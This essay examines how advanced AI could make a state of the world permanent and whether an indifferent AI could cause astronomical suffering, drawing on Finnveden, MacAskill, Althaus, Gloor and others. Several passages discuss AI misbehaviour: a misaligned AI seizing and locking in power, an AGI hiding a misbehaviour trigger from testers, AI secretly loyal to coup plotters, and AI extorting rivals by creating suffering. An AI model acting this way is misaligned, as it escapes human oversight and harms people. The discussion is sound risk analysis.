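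*Hellish existential catastrophe*, by Pablo, Gertler and Leo, treats its term as a synonym and defines it as a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale. This may cover slightly more than Yudkowsky's test. For example, a future that would have been worth 100 might instead contain 8 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. At an exchange rate of 1, it is worth 5, so humanity has lost 95% of its potential. If the units are large enough, this future contains an astronomical amount of suffering, but it is still better than extinction. Whether it is "hellish" depends on whether "negative value" means the suffering alone or the balance after subtracting the suffering from the happiness.

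On either reading, a lasting future with astronomical suffering and no happiness is hyperexistential at every exchange rate above zero, so people who classify Daniel's universe differently can agree on this case.

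## How could advanced AI make a state of the world permanent?

A cruel regime is an existential catastrophe only if the people under it have almost no prospect of ever escaping. Past regimes all fell or changed, but advanced AI might remove the main reasons why regimes end. The fullest argument for this is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to keep many features of society fixed for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would choose to do so.

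### What lock-in means

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world becomes permanent or nearly so. The feature might be a set of values, a ruler, an institution or a distribution of power, and any of these can last while the others change. An immortal dictator could rule forever while his values kept changing. A constitution could stay in force under a succession of very different governments. If rival powers divided the galaxy and none could ever take territory from another, the division would be permanent, though each power could still rewrite its own laws.

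In *The Precipice*, Ord described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because whether a change is possible depends on who would make it. A dictator might be able to free everyone tomorrow but be certain never to do so. Under their definition, a feature becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose two alliances are at war, and each has an even chance of imposing its constitution on the world. If the winner's constitution then has a 99% chance of surviving for as long as civilisation does, lock-in happens when the war ends.

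They are most concerned with "global value lock-in", in which the range of values that powerful actors might come to hold becomes much smaller, and those actors become very unlikely to adopt values outside it. By their definition, a lock-in must last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is, so one that aliens ended after a billion years would still count.

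The definition is broad enough to include human extinction. They acknowledge the drawback that it does not distinguish a rash decision to make today's best guess permanent from the settled views of a society that has thought for a very long time and is still willing to listen.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, but points out that "notable" and "significantly" don't set a precise threshold. He prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence, which an effect shows if history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes the expected value of even the distant future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Guive Assadi return to "lock-in", meaning that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever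 to leave, or starts on a course that leads to one.

Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" differently in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They mean that people rely too much on AI and lose skills as a result.

### Why earlier regimes did not last

Many rulers would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. The table lists the main things that stopped them, drawing on Finnveden and colleagues and on Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021).

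| Cause of change | Example | What would have to be different |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attack or influence | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | One power dominates, or attacks no longer succeed |
| Death and succession | Communist leaders in the Soviet Union and China died, and their successors had other ideas | Rulers, or the AI systems that stand in for them, do not die |
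| Rebellion and defection | Soldiers launch a coup, or let one go ahead | The regime no longer needs human supporters |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | There is nothing important left to invent, or the regime is too far ahead for inventions to matter |
| Natural events | The climate changes or resources run short | The regime can predict such events and survive them |

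Experts disagree about how much the death of rulers has mattered. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years if people did not age. Both could be right, because a party can stay in power while its ideology changes. But if Sandberg is right, immortality alone would do little to keep a dictator in office. To make a regime permanent, AI would have to address most of the causes in the table at once.

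### Storing a goal

The argument starts with a way to preserve what an institution's founders wanted. Writing does this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem raised by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind instead of a text. If scientists learn to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, an institution could keep copies of its founders and consult them. Otherwise, an AGI could question the founders at length about difficult cases until it could predict their answers. The founders' goal could be almost anything, such as making all future decisions democratically, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, or paying reverence to a particular religion.

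A stored mind would be digital data, and engineers already know how to protect such data from random errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them share. If each copy of a bit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The chance of error falls exponentially as the number of copies rises.

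The same method protects a computation if several machines perform each part and pass on the most common result. To keep the overall chance of error constant, the number of machines has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations, so a trillion operations need about twice as many machines as a million do.

This step assumes that AGI can run on digital hardware and that errors in different copies are independent. A meteorite that hits a data centre would destroy all the copies there at once, so an institution would keep other copies far away and replace any it lost. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could erase the goal.

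The step also assumes that there is a definite goal to store. Tomasik doubts this in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, because advanced AI may be a society of many interacting parts with no overall goal, much like an economy. He notes that even a single human brain is a collection of competing impulses. Storing whole minds partly answers this objection, as nobody then has to reduce a person's values to a formula. It does not help when the "goal" is only the changing outcome of a struggle among many agents, because someone would first have to impose a single set of values on all of them. Tomasik thinks this might be easier in a digital society than it was for past totalitarian governments, since rulers could edit rebellious impulses out of an agent's code.

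### Replacing the people who might defect

A stored goal has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Past regimes relied on soldiers, officials and engineers who had their own desires. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that AGI systems loyal to the goal take over every task the regime needs to survive, including producing energy and supplying goods. A general strike would then do the regime no serious harm, and the army would contain nobody who might side with protesters.

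MacAskill describes how a power that already dominated the world could use such systems to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then either let this AGI run the country or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. It would also store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that the working systems still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

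All this assumes a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has one, but argue that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the problem. The systems need only be as capable as humans, and they can be slow and expensive because a dominant power can forbid faster rivals. Their values need only be close to the founders' values, since a ruler might well prefer an AGI with slightly different values to centuries of human successors.

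If the problem proves too hard even in this form, Finnveden and colleagues think that people would probably go on building more capable systems until misaligned AI ruled the world. Such an AI could have its own reasons to make its rule permanent, and it might cause great suffering even if that were not its goal.

### Keeping the goal from drifting

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but the values of an AGI that runs correctly may still change. An AGI has to learn about the world to act competently, and if its values aren't separate from the rest of its thinking, what it learns could change them. People's values, for example, change with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments.

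Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original AGI to judge each important decision, so that the judge had learned nothing new beyond what the decision required. It could start several copies, give them the facts in different orders, and check whether they agreed. It could reset ordinary AI workers often, and have systems with less exposure to new information supervise those with more. If a particular argument reliably corrupted the judges, it could prevent them from seeing it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy, or change of any kind.

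In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson reviewed an earlier version of MacAskill's case and was not persuaded. He wrote that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is immortal too, he added, but "it consistently rots". These examples show that immortality isn't enough to prevent change. They are weaker evidence about an institution that can restore its original staff, which no firm or city has been able to do. Software mostly rots because the systems around it change while the program stays the same. A regime that controlled the whole world could slow those changes, though this would cause some stagnation.

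Tomasik raises the harder problem that an AGI may improve itself. He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which cannot prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong over a billion changes, because each one carries its own risk. If each change had a one in a billion chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all of them. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are practical for AI systems that learn in ways that are hard to interpret. He adds that AGIs competing with one another might be too rushed to check their changes.

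A dominant institution would face no pressure from competitors, so it could decide not to improve its AI. Or it could test each new version against the stored original, so that errors were corrected instead of accumulating. This would work only if the tests were good enough. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AGI might plan to misbehave only when it met an input it could recognise but its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a certain very large number. For such cases, they suggest close supervision and tools that read the system's internal computations. They think an institution willing to pay for adequate tools would more likely than not be able to get them, but they are less confident about alignment and drift than about the other steps.

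#### Could the system still change its mind?

A locked-in institution may choose to change, even if nothing changes it against its will. The precautions prevent only the drift that the institution wants to prevent, and its founders might want it to stay open to argument. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if all institutions that thought hard enough about ethics reached similar conclusions, those institutions could not lock in many different sets of values. Only institutions that refused to ask certain questions would keep whatever values they started with.

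MacAskill grants that a world dictator might reflect or give up power, but he gives reasons to expect that some would refuse. A dictator would never have to hear an opposing view, and nobody could make him answer one. Future technology may also let people edit their own beliefs. A zealot could make himself permanently certain that his religion was true, and a party member could prove his loyalty by making it irreversible.

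### Defeating rivals and surviving disasters

The last step deals with threats from outside the institution's own workforce. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They argue that it could keep that dominance by stopping anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a comparable power, or leaving for uninhabited parts of space.

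In the most extreme version, one loyal AGI would watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost per person would fall to about $400 a year after three decades. Finnveden and colleagues expect that much less surveillance would be enough. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a decentralised one.

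Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Ord put the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would mean one such catastrophe every million years on average. A civilisation of machines should last longer than that, because it would not catch human diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked out the sun. To last a billion years or more, it would have to leave the Earth as the sun grew hotter.

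#### What if no one power dominates?

The weakest assumption in this step is that one power gains dominance. Hanson objected that MacAskill explains this adequately only with the scenario in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity. Hanson thinks that scenario is unlikely. Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that new technology seems least likely to remove.

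Dominance might come about in several ways. The developer of the first AGI could make centuries' worth of technical progress in a few months. *Here Are The Pathways* describes how a small group within one country might stage a coup using AI systems that were secretly loyal to it. Or the major powers might agree to set up a common institution, which is the case Finnveden and colleagues have in mind when they claim that lock-in is feasible. AGI could make such an agreement easier to keep, since countries that did not trust each other could jointly build the systems that enforced it, though each would need a way to verify that the others' military machines would comply with the treaty.

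Lock-in might not require a dominant power. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because of the distances between them and because defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first groups to settle the stars could then keep them indefinitely. Tomasik is sceptical of a similar idea about wealth, that owners of capital will keep their shares of the world once machines do the work, because some investments fail and coalitions form to take property from the rich. His objection is weaker if no coalition can win a war, but nobody knows whether defence will have such an advantage.

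Unrestricted competition could also have a predictable result. Hanson distinguishes a takeover by one power from a process in which evolution makes the "fittest" values the most common. Karnofsky imagines that such a process might fill the galaxy with beings who do little except strive for resources. That outcome could be permanent even though nobody chose it.

#### Aliens

Finnveden and colleagues think it is probably possible for a society to stay stable for a trillion years, unless it is disrupted by an alien civilisation, which might be stronger than ours when the two met. Hanson expects such a meeting in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue". This is a fair point against the word "permanent", but it makes little practical difference. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of humanity's potential covers only a billion years, and a tyranny that lasted that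 long would ruin nearly all of it.

### From value lock-in to persistent path-dependence

MacAskill popularized the idea in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compared society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. He was especially interested in value lock-in, an event after which a single value system, or set of value systems, persists for an extremely long time. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a 2022 post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls three of his claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

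MacAskill's 2025 essay answers a related objection, that the effects of anything short of extinction will eventually fade. He accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. Besides AGI enforcing a constitution, he describes several other mechanisms for lock-in, including the design of new minds. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, and their makers will be able to choose what those systems value. A dictator would not need to watch his subjects if they were all designed to love him sincerely. Even a free society might design its descendants to share its current morals and so lose the chance to learn from a generation that disagreed.

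The essay also explains how rulers could turn temporary power into permanent power. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in office for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It takes 17 periods to pass a million years. If the leaders had a 90% chance of surviving each period, they would have only a 17% chance of surviving all 17. But if their risk of losing power began at 10% and halved each period, they would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. The idea works only if rulers become more secure at each stage, as they might if each stage brought better technology.

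Another argument for expecting lock-in is that it is easier to enter than to leave. Karnofsky argues that a society that opposes lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, and may need only a few years of favouring it to bring it about. If the chance of entering a permanent state were one in a thousand each year, the chance of entering one within 5,000 years would exceed 99%. The yearly chance might shrink over time, but Finnveden and colleagues reply that if it fell to nearly zero and stayed there, something must already have stabilised.

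People would also have reasons to try to make a state of the world permanent. MacAskill lists religious and political purges from the Albigensian Crusade to the Khmer Rouge as evidence that rulers often want to entrench their beliefs. Rulers with no ideology might want stability for their own safety, since AGI could fit many years' worth of technological and political upheaval into one. MacAskill's examples are better evidence that rulers want permanence than that they can achieve it, since most of those regimes are gone.

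He thinks it "reasonably likely" that events in our lifetimes will have such persistent effects. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. These are personal judgements about unprecedented events. Tomasik finds it unclear whether lasting goal preservation will ever happen. He warns that values may drift a long way first, so the values eventually preserved might be unrecognisable to anyone alive today.

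### Locking in good values

The argument applies to good goals as well as bad ones. A constitution that protected free speech and fair elections could be as permanent as a tyranny if AGI systems defended it from coups. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have already begun such a lock-in. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the institutions that follow are based on liberal ideas, the founders' values might last for an extremely long time.

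Finnveden and colleagues see a case for protecting basic human rights in this way. They suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill wrote in his 2022 book that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, a 2023 post on Crooked Timber, quotes this passage and criticises him for paying too little attention to individual conscience.

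Even admirable founders make mistakes. Madison owned slaves, and a court that could consult him forever would have been taking guidance from a slaveholder. This is a reason to decide late and leave room for revision. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends, for example, that major international laws lapse unless governments renew them, and that claiming resources in space be temporarily banned.

But someone would have to enforce such rules. MacAskill's "lock-in paradox" is that people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replied that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to impose a long period of reflection, could become the permanent power that MacAskill fears. An institution that answered to voters would be less dangerous, but it would still need enough force to stop anyone from replacing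 it.

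## What did Althaus and Gloor argue about AI and astronomical suffering?

Even if AI could make a state of the world permanent, that would not explain why the state would contain a great deal of suffering. Althaus and Gloor offered an explanation in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They complained that people who discuss smarter-than-human AI often assume it will lead to either utopia or human extinction. They thought AI might also cause suffering on an astronomical scale, even if neither the AI nor anyone else wanted it.

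### The argument and its relation to lock-in

The argument begins with a very powerful AI whose goals give no weight to suffering. Its makers may have failed completely to give it the goals they intended, or come close but left something out. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so the AI spreads through space to get them. It then builds whatever best serves its goals. Some of the things it builds may be able to suffer, and the AI would not count that suffering as a reason against building them.

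Althaus and Gloor describe a powerful and morally indifferent "optimization process" that controls the resources of a galaxy. They do not use the term "lock-in" in the main text of the article, and they only imply that nobody could correct the AI later. They mention an AI-based economy "decoupled from human interests", and no one in their scenarios can stop it.

Calling their scenario a lock-in is therefore an interpretation, though a reasonable one. If an AI took over and kept its goals, the long-run future would become much less uncertain, which is what Finnveden and colleagues mean by lock-in. But Althaus and Gloor's argument does not strictly depend on lock-in. An indifferent AI economy that lasted for a million years and then collapsed could still have caused a cosmically significant amount of suffering.

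Gloor addressed permanence more directly in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where he wrote that smarter-than-human AI would plausibly be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) considered a world "locked into" conditions that never improve, where unhappy lives would outnumber happy ones even if one counted everyone who would ever live. DiGiovanni explicitly calls the deployment of powerful AI agents an important risk factor for lock-in that leads to massive suffering.

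### Why would an AI create minds that suffer?

Althaus and Gloor expected such an AI to build worker robots, factories, machinery for settling space, and supercomputers that simulate the Earth's past for scientific purposes. It would create suffering minds "for even the slightest benefit" to its goals.

Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and has to choose between two designs of factory robot. The painless robot makes 1,000,000 paperclips a year, and the robot that suffers makes 1,000,001. The AI chooses the robot that suffers because it counts the extra paperclip but not the suffering. If it treated a robot's year of suffering as being as bad as losing just two paperclips, it would choose the painless robot.

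The example assumes that suffering is useful, and Sotala and Gloor give some reasons why it might be. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI might therefore build pain into its robots, or into parts of its own software, which Tomasik calls "suffering subroutines". Sotala and Gloor also cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions trigger specific reactions, such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage play and so help individuals build skills and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for their jobs might want the specific reactions but have little use for workers with resources of their own. Its workers could then have many bad feelings and almost no good ones.

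This is possible, but there is little reason to think it would be the best design. Evolution works by small changes to existing animals, while an engineer could start again with a warning signal that nobody feels. Sotala and Gloor themselves mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds that run on "gradients of bliss" and never need to suffer. They are also very uncertain about what consciousness and suffering require. An AI that did not care about suffering would probably create many programs that suffer if very simple ones can, but it might create far fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model.

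Simulations could cause suffering too. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer "mind crime". An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to learn about human psychology, and destroy them afterwards. It might also simulate evolution, including animals that suffer, to estimate how common intelligent civilisations are and how likely it is to meet one.

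This could happen even if the AI cared about suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine a classical utilitarian AI that takes literally Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. At that rate, taking a day to design robots that don't suffer would lose about 9 × 10^18 lives. The AI would start at once with robots that suffered, unless waiting a day would prevent a comparable amount of suffering. Another AI might care only about humans and minds sufficiently like theirs.

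### Space, threats and extinction

The scale of the suffering comes from space settlement. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a million minds around one star suffered, that would be 10^19 suffering minds, more than a billion times the present human population.

These figures describe what might be physically possible, but an AI might have no use for so many minds. Althaus and Gloor call space colonisation an attractive subgoal for "almost any powerful optimization process", but this depends on the AI's goal. An AI that wanted only to prove one theorem, or to run one factory until a fixed date, might have no reason to leave Earth. The claim is more convincing for goals that an AI could always advance further, such as making more of something.

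Suffering can also be used as a threat. In a conflict, an uncompassionate side could threaten to create suffering minds unless its compassionate opponent gave way. The threat would be pointless against an opponent that did not care, so this danger, unlike the suffering of workers or simulated animals, exists only if somebody powerful has at least partly good values.

If the compassionate side gives in, the other side has no need to carry out the threat, so the suffering comes when bargaining fails. DiGiovanni compares this to war, in which each side may do terrible harm for strategic reasons even though both would have done better to settle. AI systems would have an incentive to avoid such an outcome, but human governments also have that incentive and still go to war.

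An AI takeover could be both an existential catastrophe and a suffering catastrophe, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would be only an existential one. For example, an AI might kill everyone for the Earth's resources and then fill other star systems with workers that suffer. Gloor (2016) points out in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that outcomes in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity may still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, since the AI might fill space with either lifeless machinery or suffering minds.

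### How likely is at least one of these scenarios?

Althaus and Gloor accept that each scenario is speculative, perhaps extremely so, but argue that the prediction of vast suffering is disjunctive, meaning that it comes true if any one of many scenarios happens. Each may be improbable while the chance of at least one is fairly high. They add that people tend to misjudge such probabilities through the disjunction fallacy, in which they judge a whole set of possibilities to be less likely than one of its members. An example is thinking that someone is more likely to live in Paris than in France.

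Suppose there are ten independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a 1% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one is about 9.6%.

But the routes are probably not independent, since most of them require some of the same things. Digital minds have to be able to suffer, someone has to settle space on a large scale, and nobody who objects can have the power to intervene. The table shows what happens if all ten routes require one shared condition, each route still has a 1% chance overall, and the routes are independent once the condition holds.

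| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it holds | Chance of at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

If ten routes each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is between 1% and 10%, however they are related. Dependence can therefore remove most of the increase that Althaus and Gloor expect from adding up the routes. It also makes the shared condition much more important, because if the condition in the 5% row turned out to hold, the chance of at least one route would rise to 89%. Studying whether software can suffer would improve the estimate more than thinking of an eleventh route.

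The 1% figure is an illustration, and Althaus and Gloor do not estimate the probability of any route. If each of the ten routes had a one-in-a-million chance, the total would be at most one in a hundred thousand. The disjunction argument therefore does not show that the risk is large, but it is a good reason not to dismiss the whole risk just because one route sounds far-fetched.

Althaus and Gloor also make the stronger claim that if even one possible action would increase the AI's total utility and involve vast suffering, the AI would pursue it "without reservation". This does not follow, because an AI that maximises something takes the best action available, and an action can be beneficial without being the best. If a painless method works better, the AI will use it. The claim holds only if there is at least one case in which every painless method is worse for the AI's goal. Such a case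 may well exist in a large and complicated economy, but Althaus and Gloor do not show that it would.

Their evidence from history is evolution, another process with no concern for suffering, which filled the world with miserable wild animals. They rightly say that this supports the worry only weakly. It is one example, and natural selection could not look ahead and choose a painless alternative as a superintelligent designer could. But it does show that suffering can arise on a huge scale without anyone intending it.

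### Could the future be a million times happier than it is miserable?

Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a lot more, if a unit of happiness counts as much as a unit of suffering. But they object to the optimists' ratio of a million units of happiness to one of suffering, which is hard to accept if the risk of astronomical suffering is more than negligible. They argue that this ratio leaves almost no room for model uncertainty, the possibility that one's whole way of predicting the future is mistaken.

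Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model that predicts a million units of happiness for every unit of suffering. They give the other 1% to a model in which happiness and suffering are equal, and both models predict the same total amount of experience. Set that total at 1. Expected suffering is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005

and expected happiness is about 0.995, so the ratio has fallen to about 199 to one. To keep it at even half a million to one, they could give the second model a probability of only about two in a million. Nobody can be that confident about the distant future.

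This calculation assumes that the second model's future would be as full of minds as the first's. If that future held only a thousandth as much experience, the ratio would be about 165,000 to one. An optimist could argue that a civilisation trying to create happiness would produce much more of it than an indifferent one would produce of any kind of experience.

Sotala and Gloor report an argument for this kind of optimism by Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Shulman considers civilisations that use some of their resources to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible from each unit of energy. If both take equal resources to produce, even a weak preference for pleasure could make total happiness greater than total suffering. Net suffering would then be unlikely unless a single uncompassionate power prevented anyone from producing pleasure in this way. Shulman's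 argument is compatible with Sotala and Gloor's reply that the same technology also makes astronomical suffering more likely, because it would make it easier to extort others by creating suffering.

Althaus and Gloor also offer psychological explanations for extreme optimism. People overestimate the chance of good events, confuse what they want with what is likely, and find it depressing to think about vast suffering. These are reasons to check an optimistic estimate, but they don't show that it is wrong. People who choose careers working on s-risks may have the opposite bias.

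### Would an indifferent AI also create happy minds?

In a note, Althaus and Gloor raise the objection that an AI indifferent to suffering would also be indifferent to happiness, so it might create happy minds ("happy subroutines") as readily as unhappy ones. They give two replies.

One reply is that the suffering will tend to matter more to anyone who gives at least somewhat more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. If the AI created equal amounts of both, its future would have zero value at an exchange rate of 1 and negative value at any higher rate. But the amounts might not be equal. If the AI created three times as much happiness as suffering, as in Daniel's universe, its future would be good on balance at any rate below 3.

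The other reply relies on Yudkowsky's view that human values are complex and fragile, so only a small proportion of possible arrangements of matter would contain anything people value highly. Strong suffering probably requires less specific conditions, so it is more likely to arise by accident. Althaus and Gloor illustrate this with a Boltzmann brain, an imaginary brain that forms by chance from randomly moving particles and lasts for a few seconds. Many people would not care much whether such a brain felt intense happiness, because the experience would not be connected to a life or to anyone's plans, but they might still care if it were in agony.

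The example may accurately describe what many people value, but it would not persuade a hedonist, who thinks that only the quality of experience matters and that a few seconds of bliss are therefore good wherever they happen. The comparison of possible arrangements is also less relevant than it seems, because an AI would choose minds for their usefulness rather than at random. The balance would therefore depend on whether happy or unhappy minds work better.

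Sotala and Gloor quote a passage in which Bostrom imagines uploaded human minds that work constantly for decades and wish they had never been born. Bostrom points out that nobody can be sure that happy minds are the most productive. Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that his reasons hold only if economic pressure happens to favour well-being. The safest conclusion is that nobody can predict the balance of happiness and suffering in a world run by an indifferent AI.

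Althaus and Gloor's claim that AI poses an s-risk does not depend on that balance, because happiness elsewhere does not reduce the amount of suffering. The objection matters only for deciding whether the whole future would be worse than an empty universe.

### Is it easier to avoid the worst outcomes than to reach the best?

Althaus and Gloor conclude that some people should specialise in avoiding the worst outcomes. They concede that compassionate people in control of the future could probably create more happiness than they could prevent suffering. But they argue that achieving a future with vast happiness and no vast suffering requires a great deal of control, like hitting a bullseye in the space of all possible outcomes. Avoiding the very bad regions of that space might be easier. They use the term "worst-case AI safety" for work that tries to make the worst failures of AI less likely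 rather than get everything right.

Suppose a utopia requires ten independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance. The chance that all ten go right is about 11%. Making one of them certain raises the overall chance to only about 13%, because the other nine can still fail.

This reasoning conflicts with the disjunction argument. If there are many independent routes to astronomical suffering, avoiding it also requires many things to go right, because people have to block every route. With ten independent routes at 1% each, completely blocking one reduces the total risk only from 9.6% to 8.6%.

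The conflict is less serious if the routes share a cause that people can influence. In the 5% row of the table, halving the chance of the shared condition halves the total risk, from 4.5% to about 2.2%. As the paperclip example suggests, an AI that gave even a little weight to suffering would avoid many of the harmful designs and simulations at once. Worst-case safety therefore looks most promising when the routes depend strongly on one another, which is also when adding them up raises the total risk least.

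Sotala and Gloor propose some measures of this kind. AI developers could build in a fallback goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety tests. They could also give an AI only the task of buying time while people worked on the harder problem of specifying its goals. Sotala and Gloor also recommend Yudkowsky's proposal to keep a full description of human values out of an AI's goals. A single reversed sign could make an AI with such a description pursue the exact opposite. Without the description, the AI would lack the information to work out what people would find worse than death.

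These measures have difficulties too. People with different values would have to agree on the safety tests, and the fallback would have to start only when it should. The obvious fallback goal, reducing suffering, could backfire if the AI had rivals, because other AI systems would know that they could coerce it by creating suffering or threatening to.

Even if the worst outcomes are easier to avoid, preventing them may not be the best use of effort. According to DiGiovanni, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, so there may be less room to lower their probability. People who want to reduce suffering also disagree about whether to concentrate on AI. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding (2018) quotes Gloor's essay on AI paragraph by paragraph and explains where he disagrees, although he shares Gloor's aim and greatly respects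 his work.

### Would solving alignment be enough?

In their 2017 paper, Sotala and Gloor gave more attention to how AI might prevent suffering. They suggested that a superintelligence with good values could establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could then stop a race in which competitors had to exploit suffering workers or go out of business, and prevent cruel people from using new technology to torment simulated minds. They therefore recommended general work on the alignment problem as one way to reduce s-risks.

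Althaus and Gloor also thought it could be particularly dangerous for an AI to learn human values almost correctly, because it might give too much weight to the wrong ones. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that learned from such attitudes might consider many things more important than avoiding suffering, or even glorify suffering. Writers on s-risks call such a case a near miss, meaning that an attempt to give AI good values almost succeeds and leads to a worse outcome than complete failure would.

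DiGiovanni is more doubtful about alignment as a remedy. His guide states that it appears neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

Alignment may be insufficient because an aligned AI does what the people who control it want, and they may not care about the minds it creates. They might want it to spread life through space without doing much about the suffering in those lives. Alignment would also give a malevolent ruler a powerful and obedient tool. Progress on alignment that stopped just short of success could also make near misses more likely. DiGiovanni gives a small real example of such an error. Because of a bug, OpenAI once trained a language model to produce the outputs that people rated worst, instead of training it to avoid them.

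How much to worry about indifferent human masters depends partly on how people treat those who cannot resist. Sotala and Gloor point to the transatlantic slave trade and factory farming as cases where new technology let people cause suffering for their own benefit. But they also report the view of Ben West, a writer on effective altruism, that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People created factory farms out of a desire for efficiency, and could close them for the same reason if meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from animals. West does not think this rules out massive suffering in the future. An efficient civilisation would give up cruelty only when a painless method was at least as cheap.

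Preventing astronomical suffering may not require alignment, because an AI can have the wrong goals without causing much suffering. Developers might fail to give an AI their own goals but still prevent it from becoming vengeful or willing to carry out threats. DiGiovanni suggests this may require solving only parts of the problem of controlling AI behaviour. He recommends research on how AI systems with different goals could bargain successfully, so that conflicts would be less likely to end in deliberate harm. If such research succeeded but alignment failed, humanity might still lose control of its future or die out.

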